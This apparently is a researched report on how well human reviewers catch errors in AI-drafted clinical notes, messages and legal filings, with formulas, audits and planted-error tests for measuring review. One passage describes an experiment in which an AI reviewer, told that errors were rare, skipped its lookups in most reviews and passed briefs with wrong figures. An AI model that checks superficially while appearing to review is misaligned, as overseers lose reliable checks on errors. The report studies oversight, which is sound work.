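| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The totals are correct, although the paper's breakdown by type of note is off by one in the first row. But the percentages are shares of notes, not of errors. Two checks reduced the number of notes with a significant error by 121, and the transcriptionists' check accounted for 106 of that reduction. Most clinics that use AI drafts don't pay anyone to do that job and rely on the clinician's approval, which in this study reduced the number of notes with a significant error from 32 to 17.

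That is still a useful improvement, and the doctors had the harder task, since a professional had already removed the easier errors. But some doctors clearly didn't read closely. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with a row of question marks, and the doctor is supposed to fill in the missing words. Sixteen signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

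Evidence on actual AI scribes is more recent but doesn't include what share of errors people catch. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at UC Davis, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts. Eighteen percent of those left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5 percent contained something nobody had said. In 5.3 percent, the physician judged that an error could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

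The physicians rated notes from their own appointments, so they knew what had happened. But these numbers include only the errors they noticed, so the real error rate could be higher. The pilot also doesn't show how many errors reached the patient's record.

The software company also supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 14.9 percent of them unedited. Many of those notes may have needed no correction, since 68 percent of the rated drafts had no reported problems. The differences between physicians are more worrying: on average, one changed 1.9 percent of the words and another changed 69.3 percent. Some of that is probably due to style or specialty, but "a physician reviewed this note" can describe very different amounts of work.

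### Why omissions are hard to notice

In one dictation in Zhou's study, the doctor said a patient could take the opioid painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed." The transcriptionist and the doctor both missed the omission, and the doctor signed a note prescribing the drug every four hours. The remaining text looked like a normal prescription.

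A false statement appears in the draft, so the reviewer can check it. If the draft says that the patient has diabetes, the reviewer can look in the record. To find an omission, the reviewer must go through the conversation or the record, decide what matters, and check whether each important item is in the draft. That takes longer, and a reviewer who relies on memory can't notice that an item is missing if they have forgotten it.

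Omissions are common in AI-written notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47 percent of note sentences contained invented information, while the notes left out relevant content from 3.45 percent of the sentences in the original transcripts. Forty-four percent of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7 percent of the omissions. Serious inventions therefore affected about 0.65 percent of note sentences, and serious omissions about 0.58 percent of transcript sentences. A reviewer who looks only for false statements could overlook nearly half of the serious problems.

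Humans also leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues mention a comparison in which AI summaries omitted less than clinicians' summaries but added more irrelevant and invented details. Visible errors can be hard to catch too. In Biro's experiment, 15 of the 20 doctors missed the child's diabetic emergency, and at least 13 missed the misspelled drug name on the screen.

### Automation bias in mammogram readers

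The best-known experiment on automation bias tested radiologists rather than people who edit text. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system.

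The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the advice was wrong.

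*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the figures of about 80 percent in the first column come from images with correct advice, which probably raised them above the radiologists' accuracy without help. If the radiologists would have been right 65 percent of the time without advice, for example, some of the gap would come from good advice helping them, and the harm from bad advice would be smaller than the table suggests.

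The setting was also artificial. Thirty percent of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and the radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that experts can follow bad advice from a machine, but it doesn't show how often they do so at work.

Sánchez cites another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so a reviewer wouldn't necessarily be more skeptical of a colleague's draft than of an AI's.

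An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British mammogram readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found a median of 71 percent on their own but only 39 percent with the AI. The readers seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as a sign of nothing to find. Similarly, a reviewer who sees no warning about an omission in a drafted message assumes that none is needed.

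Despite these results, AI can improve mammogram reading overall, because help from a system that is usually right can outweigh the cases in which it misleads people. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI support. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. They correctly cleared the same share of healthy women and had 44 percent fewer images to read.

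### Fewer errors in a cardiology trial

A cardiology trial published in February 2026 is stronger evidence in favor of people working with AI, because outside experts checked the final product. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, using the records of 107 real patients referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease.

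Two general cardiologists, from a pool of nine, assessed each patient's records, with access to the written test reports and the raw data, including heart scans. One of the two, chosen at random, could also read an assessment that AMIE had already written and ask AMIE questions. A subspecialist in inherited heart disease then compared the cardiologists' two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

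| Result | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |
| Subspecialist preferred this assessment overall | 46.7% | 32.7% |

In the remaining cases, the subspecialist judged the two assessments equal. Of the assisted assessments, 14 had a significant error, compared with 26 of the others. The difference is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. The drop in omissions is larger and more certain, which is notable because reviewers of a draft tend to miss omissions. A thorough draft can remind doctors of things they would have forgotten.

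The trial gives less information about how well the cardiologists caught AMIE's own mistakes. They reported a clinically significant hallucination (an invented statement) in 6.5 percent of cases, or seven patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify such inventions, but a cardiologist who believed an invented finding would not have reported it. The trial did not independently measure what share of inventions the cardiologists caught, so this conclusion is the researchers' judgment.

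Even so, the main result doesn't depend on those reports. The subspecialists found fewer errors in the assisted assessments, and they should have found more if the cardiologists had accepted many dangerous fabrications.

The conditions were better than in most clinics. After each case, the cardiologists recorded on an assessment form whether AMIE had invented or omitted anything, which reminded them to look. They could also challenge AMIE's claims, and when a cardiologist questioned its description of a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the scan report, AMIE withdrew the claim. The general cardiologists were also working on rare diseases outside their usual expertise, so they had a lot to gain from help. A nurse answering routine questions about a familiar drug may gain less.

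AMIE has not been tested this way on live patients, and the subspecialists worked at the institution where the team had refined the system. An earlier trial with 50 doctors also shows that a good model doesn't automatically improve its user's work. Sánchez reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Those doctors apparently failed to use good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias, so a reviewer can also make a draft worse.

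### Invented citations in court

US federal courts had a form of mandatory sign-off long before generative AI. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and the judge can fine or otherwise punish them if it cites a case that doesn't exist. This should be a favorable setting for human review, since the lawyer is an expert, is personally responsible, and can look up a case in a legal database in a minute or two.

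Some lawyers still don't check the citations in AI drafts. The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, in which lawyers in New York had cited cases that ChatGPT invented. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025. By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill AI.

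About 40 percent of the US decisions in the database involved a lawyer. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted 582 of these, with 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 10. Most of the other US decisions presumably involve people who represented themselves.

There has been a similar rise in Canada. Writers for Law360 Canada independently searched public decisions and found that courts had flagged nonexistent cases in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 82 of these 111 decisions, the court found or presumed that someone had used AI.

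These counts can't show how often lawyers fail to check AI drafts, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and checked successfully. If US lawyers filed 100,000 AI-drafted documents in 2026, 361 bad ones would be about 1 in 277; if they filed 10 million, about 1 in 27,700. To work out how often lawyers catch invented cases, researchers would also need to know how many drafts contained one before the lawyer read them.

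The database also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them, because Charlotin includes only court decisions. It does include a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. The increase may partly reflect more lawyers using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers looking harder, as well as more careless review.

The cases do show that a signature with real penalties behind it doesn't guarantee that the signer has read and checked the text. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This rule is easier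 to follow than a general duty to review because it is more specific, but careful lawyers already did these checks.

Lawyers also need to check citations against the right source. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that specialized legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though they retrieve real documents before they answer. A lawyer who asks one AI tool to confirm another's citation may get a second wrong answer. A draft can also invent a quotation from a real case or misstate what the case stands for, and the lawyer has to read the case to find out.

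### Expertise, time, sources and rare errors

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect reviewers, though not completely. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice on mammograms more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The pattern was even clearer in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called healthy scans normal in 63.3 percent of readings, but this fell to 23.3 percent when the AI wrongly marked the scan. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3 percent. With only 30 readings per group, this doesn't prove that experts are immune, especially given the mammogram results.

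General training about AI may not be enough to protect people from errors in its drafts. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The researchers gave half of them a language model's advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course didn't eliminate the effect of the errors, and we can't tell whether it reduced that effect because the trial included no untrained doctors.

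Expertise may also fade with disuse. In four Polish clinics, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so differences between the patients may explain the drop. If the effect is real, clinics that rely on experts to catch AI errors may need to let them practice without AI.

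The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers catch errors is mostly indirect. UC San Diego's physicians typically spent about half a minute reading a message and a minute replying, while clinicians in a simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. The main experiments on catching errors didn't give some reviewers more time than others, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would catch with another minute. The court cases suggest that time alone isn't enough, since lawyers usually have longer than a nurse with a full inbox and some still don't look up the citations.

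Drafts that need too much editing can waste reviewers' time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the Dartmouth team, guesses that a draft saves substantial effort only if the clinician has to change less than 30 percent of it. Clinicians who have to rewrite most of a draft may do better to write the message from scratch, which would also keep the draft from anchoring them.

Access to the original information matters in several of these studies. Zhou's transcriptionists had the recording and removed most of the serious errors. In the cardiology trial, AMIE flagged two different measurements of a patient's heart function as a sign that one test must be wrong. The cardiologist saw from the chart that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the tests. AMIE didn't have the dates, and a reviewer who had seen only its text could not have corrected the mistake.

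Some errors are impossible for a single reviewer to spot, even with the full record. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that was supposed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the pattern. The same could happen when a model repeats a mistake in messages to many clinicians.

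Reviewers may be worse at catching errors when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less alert because most of the drafts were fine. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one thing after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They trace the underlying idea to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who argued that the better an automated system works, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

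We can't tell from these experiments how strong this effect is, because errors were so common in them. The advice or draft was wrong in 4 of 18 messages for Biro's doctors, 12 of 40 mammograms for the radiologists, and 3 of 6 cases for the doctors who had taken the AI course. If a better model made a serious mistake in only 1 of every 500 replies, a nurse who reviews 40 drafts a day would see one about every two and a half working weeks, on average. None of the experiments tested people under conditions like these.

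## How to measure what a human check adds

A reviewer can correct a dangerous draft, miss the danger, or damage a draft that was fine. To know whether its reviewers do more good than harm, a clinic has to estimate how often each of these happens, which it can't do from a count of approved messages. Calculating the net effect from these rates is simple, but estimating them reliably is much harder.

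### The formula for escaped errors

A first estimate needs only these quantities:

- q, the share of drafts that contain a serious error
- d, the catch rate, or the share of those drafts that the reviewer corrects
- i, the share of sound drafts that the reviewer spoils by adding a serious error

If AI writes N drafts, the number that reach readers with a serious error is:

escaped errors = N × [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)i]

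The first part is the number of errors the reviewer missed, and the second is the number the reviewer introduced. Without review, Nq errors remain, so review helps only if qd is larger than (1 − q)i.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI drafts 1,000 replies, 5 percent contain a serious error, and reviewers spoil 1 percent of the sound ones.

| Catch rate | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total escaped |
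|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 40% | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 19% | 40.5 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 15% | 42.5 | 9.5 | 52 |

At a catch rate of 40 percent, review removes about a fifth of the errors. At 15 percent it makes things slightly worse, even though reviewers still correct seven or eight dangerous drafts. Staff would probably remember those catches and conclude that review works.

Local review put new errors into most of the consent forms in the tuberculosis trials, but people easily forget about i because editing feels like improvement. A clinician could introduce an error into the blood-thinner reply by shortening "keep taking it unless your cardiologist tells you to stop" to "ask your dentist whether to stop." The 1 percent in the table is a guess, since nobody seems to have published an estimate of i for patient messages.

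The errors that reviewers introduce matter more when drafts are better. If the share of drafts with errors (q) falls to 1 percent and reviewers still introduce errors into 1 percent of correct drafts (i), they have to catch 99 percent of the original errors to remove as many as they add. Reviewers who see fewer errors may edit less, which would lower i, but they may also read less carefully.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a similar pair of rates for AI-drafted legal documents: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The first rate is not quite the reverse of i, because a lawyer who replaces a correct paragraph with another correct one wastes time but does no harm. New York's court rules and bar guidance tell lawyers to review AI-assisted work carefully, and Williams finds that they also repeatedly call for error rates that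 nobody has.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even a check that removes errors can cost more than it saves. If the reviewer introduces no new errors, a full check pays when:

q × d × cost of an escaped error > cost of the check

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes 600 minutes to deal with later. If the check catches every error, checking all drafts saves time only when more than 4.5 percent of them (27 ÷ 600) are wrong.

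When reviewers are weaker, a larger share of drafts must be flawed for review to be worthwhile. If reviewers catch half of the flawed drafts, that threshold doubles to 9 percent. If they also spoil 1 percent of sound drafts, it rises to about 10.8 percent.

Minutes are a reasonable unit for measuring the harm from an error in a financial brief, but not from one that causes a stroke. Suppose that 1 percent of AI-drafted replies contain a serious error, that a check takes three minutes, and that the clinician catches a third of the errors, about the rate in Biro's experiment. Catching one error then takes 15 hours of checking. If that error would have caused a stroke, the check is well worth the time, provided that i is close to zero. But the clinic pays for the checking while the patient suffers the stroke, so a clinic that considers only its own budget may check too little.

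Lijo also models a worker who chooses how long to check each draft. As a better AI model improves the drafts, a worker who correctly weighs checking time against errors would spend less time on each one, but the share sent with an error would stay the same until the drafts were good enough to send unchecked. Nobody has tested this prediction on people.

Reviewers' beliefs about q can matter as much as q itself. Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. Thirty percent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the model was given the true rate, it let no errors through. When the instructions put the rate at 3 percent, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values the experiment assigned, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors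 added 135 minutes later. The model corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up the relevant line, so errors got through because it hadn't looked.

That experiment used one AI model whose instructions stated the costs, so it is only weak evidence about people. But a nurse whose manager says the drafts are 99 percent accurate has a similar reason to stop opening the patient's record.

### When volume outgrows the reviewers' time

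Naito points out that an organization sees the errors its reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, so it may not notice when they are overloaded. Suppose the reviewers of those 1,000 drafts have 50 hours, or three minutes per draft. The volume then doubles but their hours don't, and the rush lowers their catch rate from 40 to 25 percent (also an invented number).

| | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
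|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drafts, three minutes each | 20 | 39.5 |
| 2,000 drafts, 90 seconds each | 25 | 94 |
| 2,000 drafts, three minutes for half and nothing for the rest | 20 | 89.5 |

In the second row, the reviewers catch more errors than before, but the number they miss more than doubles, so the catch count alone would suggest progress where there is none. With these numbers, it's better to read half of the drafts properly than to skim them all, although AB 3030 encourages clinics to skim.

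There is some evidence that less time makes review worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. A clinic can also limit the growth by deciding which messages AI drafts.

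### Planted errors

The most direct way to find d is to put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. Medical researchers tested peer reviewers this way long before generative AI. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* to take part and added nine major errors to each of three papers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the reviewers found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages had a similar catch rate, so low catch rates aren't unique to AI-written text.

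A good test also includes sound drafts, because otherwise it can't measure i. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to rate teaching videos and then showed them an AI system's scores. The team had secretly changed some of these scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and compared the experts' reactions to 26 altered scores and 80 correct ones. Given a random pair of one altered and one correct score, using the experts' agreement ratings to pick out the altered one would work about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

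Dong and colleagues also measured separately whether the experts doubted a wrong score and whether they moved their own ratings toward it. A clinic should make the same distinction, because a nurse who doubts a draft but sends it anyway hasn't protected the patient.

Writing good planted errors takes skilled work. *EduPanel* had to discard 8 of its 34 altered scores, in some cases because the experts' own views of the right score were unclear. In a clinic, the software must also hold back any planted draft that the reviewer approves, so that no patient receives it.

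People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as they usually are at work. Because of this prevalence effect, a test in which one draft in five is faulty will probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes the effect to a systematic bias, so combining several reviewers' judgments won't necessarily cancel it.

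A clinic could plant errors at a more realistic rate, but the test would be slow. At one planted error in 200 drafts, a nurse who reviews 40 drafts a day would need 250 working days to see 50 planted errors. Planting errors more often may keep reviewers alert, which is useful, but the clinic would then be measuring a better review than the one it had before.

*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), suggests a similar option for AI decisions about people. In "mystery shopping," an organization gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The ICO also warns that reviewers can introduce new errors, and it expects organizations to have controls against this.

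### Edit logs and audits

Edit logs are the easiest data to collect, because software can save the AI's draft and the sent message automatically. The ICO also expects organizations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. But logs alone aren't enough to estimate d, because an edit doesn't prove that anyone checked the facts.

The log is much more useful if a second clinician audits a random sample of it. The auditor compares both versions with the patient's record, ideally without knowing which version is which, and marks the serious errors in each. This gives q, d and i. Zhou's team used much the same method on dictated notes.

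Audits take a lot of time, though. At five minutes per version, auditing 1,000 drafts before and after review takes about 167 hours. With the invented numbers above, the sample would contain only about 50 faulty drafts, so if the measured catch rate were 40 percent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 54 percent. Auditing only the sent messages would halve the work and show how many errors remain, but not whether the reviewer had removed any.

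Auditors miss errors too, especially omissions. Lijo notes that if an audit misses the same share of errors on both sides of a comparison, it understates the difference but can't create a false one.

Audits can also show when it is safe to stop checking every draft. If an auditor finds no errors in k randomly chosen drafts, the clinic can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ k. About 67 drafts without an error are enough for the 4.5 percent threshold. For an error that matters even at 1 in 1,000, the clinic would need about 3,000, and it would have to start again for a new model or a new type of message.

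Utah is trying staged audits on AI systems that renew prescriptions, a different task from writing messages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a pilot run by Doctronic, in which physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterward. A co-founder told Fortune (2026) that the company would then check a random 10 percent. For a second company, Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce says that the rate of physician agreement with the AI must exceed 98 percent in the first 250 cases and 99 percent in the next 1,000.

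Doctronic said in January 2026 that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, or 97 percent counting a second physician's opinion. The measures may differ, but both pilot figures would fall short of the standard for Legion.

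Agreement is also a weak substitute for accuracy. If a physician approves a dangerous renewal because the AI recommended it, that counts as agreement, and these physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review. Grading disagreements by severity helps, because five trivial ones in 250 are better than one that could kill somebody. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the company had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk," but that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

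### Random comparisons and tests on readers

An audit can show that a reviewer removed errors from a text, but not that removing them helped readers. To test that, a clinic could randomly assign patients to receive reviewed or unreviewed messages. This is acceptable only where a mistake would do little harm, such as in messages about parking or what to bring to an appointment. A clinic should not send unreviewed replies about blood thinners as an experiment, but it could randomly assign those drafts to two kinds of review, such as an ordinary read-through and a checklist.

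A clinic running a randomized comparison would need about 6,000 messages in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5 percent to 3.95 percent. Auditing all 12,000 at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If the clinic only wants to know how many errors reviewers remove, comparing the same drafts before and after review requires far fewer messages.

A random comparison is more useful for deciding whether to use AI drafts at all, because the alternative is a clinician writing the message alone. Lijo recommends that auditors judge the final texts without knowing how each was written, and that researchers report the time saved alongside the extra errors. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an extra error is less harmful than losing 600 minutes of working time.

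Blind judging is practical on a small scale. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) is a randomized, blinded comparison of 18 AI-written and 18 human-written summaries of medical evidence. A sample that small can reveal a large difference in quality but would probably miss a serious error that occurs in 1 percent of texts.

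To find out what readers understand, researchers need to ask them questions about what the message says. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients rated AI summaries of scan reports as easier to understand than the originals. These ratings are encouraging, but they measure opinion, which was a poor guide to comprehension in the stroke experiment. After the blood-thinner reply, asking patients "Will you take tomorrow's dose?" would test comprehension better than asking whether the reply was easy to understand.

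Detecting a rise from 70 to 80 percent correct on one such question would take about 290 readers for each version. Online volunteers could be recruited fairly cheaply, though they won't read the way a worried patient does. A clinic can't test every reply this way, but it can test the common types and any standard paragraph that goes into hundreds of messages.

### Changes to the review itself

Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. Clinicians can partly address this by forming their own judgment before they see the draft. For the blood-thinner question, the clinician might open the record, write "stent two months ago, don't stop, call cardiology," then check whether the draft covers those points.

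*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes software that requires reviewers to finish their own assessment of a document before they see the AI's. It then displays the two side by side. The team demonstrated it on a single research paper and did not test whether it helped reviewers catch more errors.

The *EduPanel* experts also gave their own ratings first. After they saw the AI's scores, their average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which favors the AI, and people may improve on a second look even without seeing AI scores. Judging first is still worth trying because it takes little time. If the note takes 30 seconds, a nurse with 40 drafts a day spends 20 minutes a day on these notes.

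Clinics could also use a filter to send only the risky drafts to a person, but this helps only if the filter is good enough at picking out faulty drafts. Suppose the reviewers of the original 1,000 drafts read just 300 of them, for ten minutes each instead of three, and their catch rate rises to 70 percent. If those 300 include 35 of the 50 faulty drafts, about 28 messages go out with errors, compared with 39.5 when reviewers read everything quickly. If the filter is no better than chance, the 300 include only 15 faulty drafts, and about 42 messages go out with errors.

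AI systems differ a lot in how well they help people choose which answers to check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 systems answer audit questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system also stated its confidence, which could help decide which answers to pass to a clinician. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent accuracy, the first needed human review of 39.2 percent of its answers and the second only 29.6 percent.

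A target of 76 percent is far too low for advice about drugs, but the method is sound. Chatrath and colleagues used some of the cases to choose the rule for passing on answers, then tested it on others. A clinic that uses such a filter should also have someone read a random sample of the drafts it lets through, because otherwise no one would check a draft that is confident but wrong. Fixed rules can also help. Legion's system must pass a request to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a human.

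A word limit might make review easier, since a shorter draft has fewer statements to check and AI drafts tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies. In Lijo's example, cutting a full check from 27 minutes to nine would lower the threshold from 4.5 to 1.5 percent, so checking would be worthwhile even for much better drafts. But the model might cut the warning and keep the pleasantries. Readers of the three-page stroke form scored lower than readers of the 14-page one, probably for a similar reason. A limit therefore needs a list of facts that must stay in, and nobody seems to have tested such a limit on AI-drafted messages.

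Training reviewers, the most obvious change, has a poor record. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomized trials with 616 peer reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback made no clear difference to the quality of their reports. Results varied widely between trials, so some kinds of training may work.

### AI as the first checker

An AI system can check a draft before the human reviewer opens it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested such checks by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures,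 and no system flagged the omission.

The best single result is far above the BMJ reviewers' average of about a third, although the papers and errors were different. That result cost about four cents per error found. Adding different models found more errors, but running the same model three times did not. A clinic would therefore probably gain more from a checker made by a different company than from asking the drafting model to check again. The systems date from March to June 2026, so current ones may do better.

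Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could be the main drawback. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were right. If a person needs a minute to assess each comment, checking one paper's comments takes most of an hour. *To Err Is Human* (2025) shows how to test an AI checker for both false alarms and missed errors. It judged each of the 316 problems that its system had flagged in published papers, and separately planted 90 mistakes to see how many the system would find.

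A flag also does nothing until a person acts on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the US food aid program. It assumes that AI flags 80 percent of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors it flags, so together they fix 64 percent of detectable errors. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, raising their success rate from 60 to 100 percent increased the number of jurisdictions that met the target for payment errors from 17 to 21. When they also did ordinary reviews of other cases, the same improvement increased the number from 24 to 27. The ordinary reviews helped because the AI could not detect some types of error.

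Naito objects that an AI checker must be checked too, and that a person who relies on an unverified one is certifying something nobody has reviewed. That is a good reason to test the checker first, which is easier than testing people. The clinic can run it on 1,000 planted errors overnight, without the fatigue that would affect a person, and repeat the test whenever the software changes.

The more serious danger is that reviewers treat a draft without flags as safe, as the mammogram readers seem to have done, and overlook omissions that the AI checker also missed. A clinic could have the AI compare each statement in the draft with the patient's record, and have the clinician decide what the reply must contain before opening the draft. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against an ordinary read-through.
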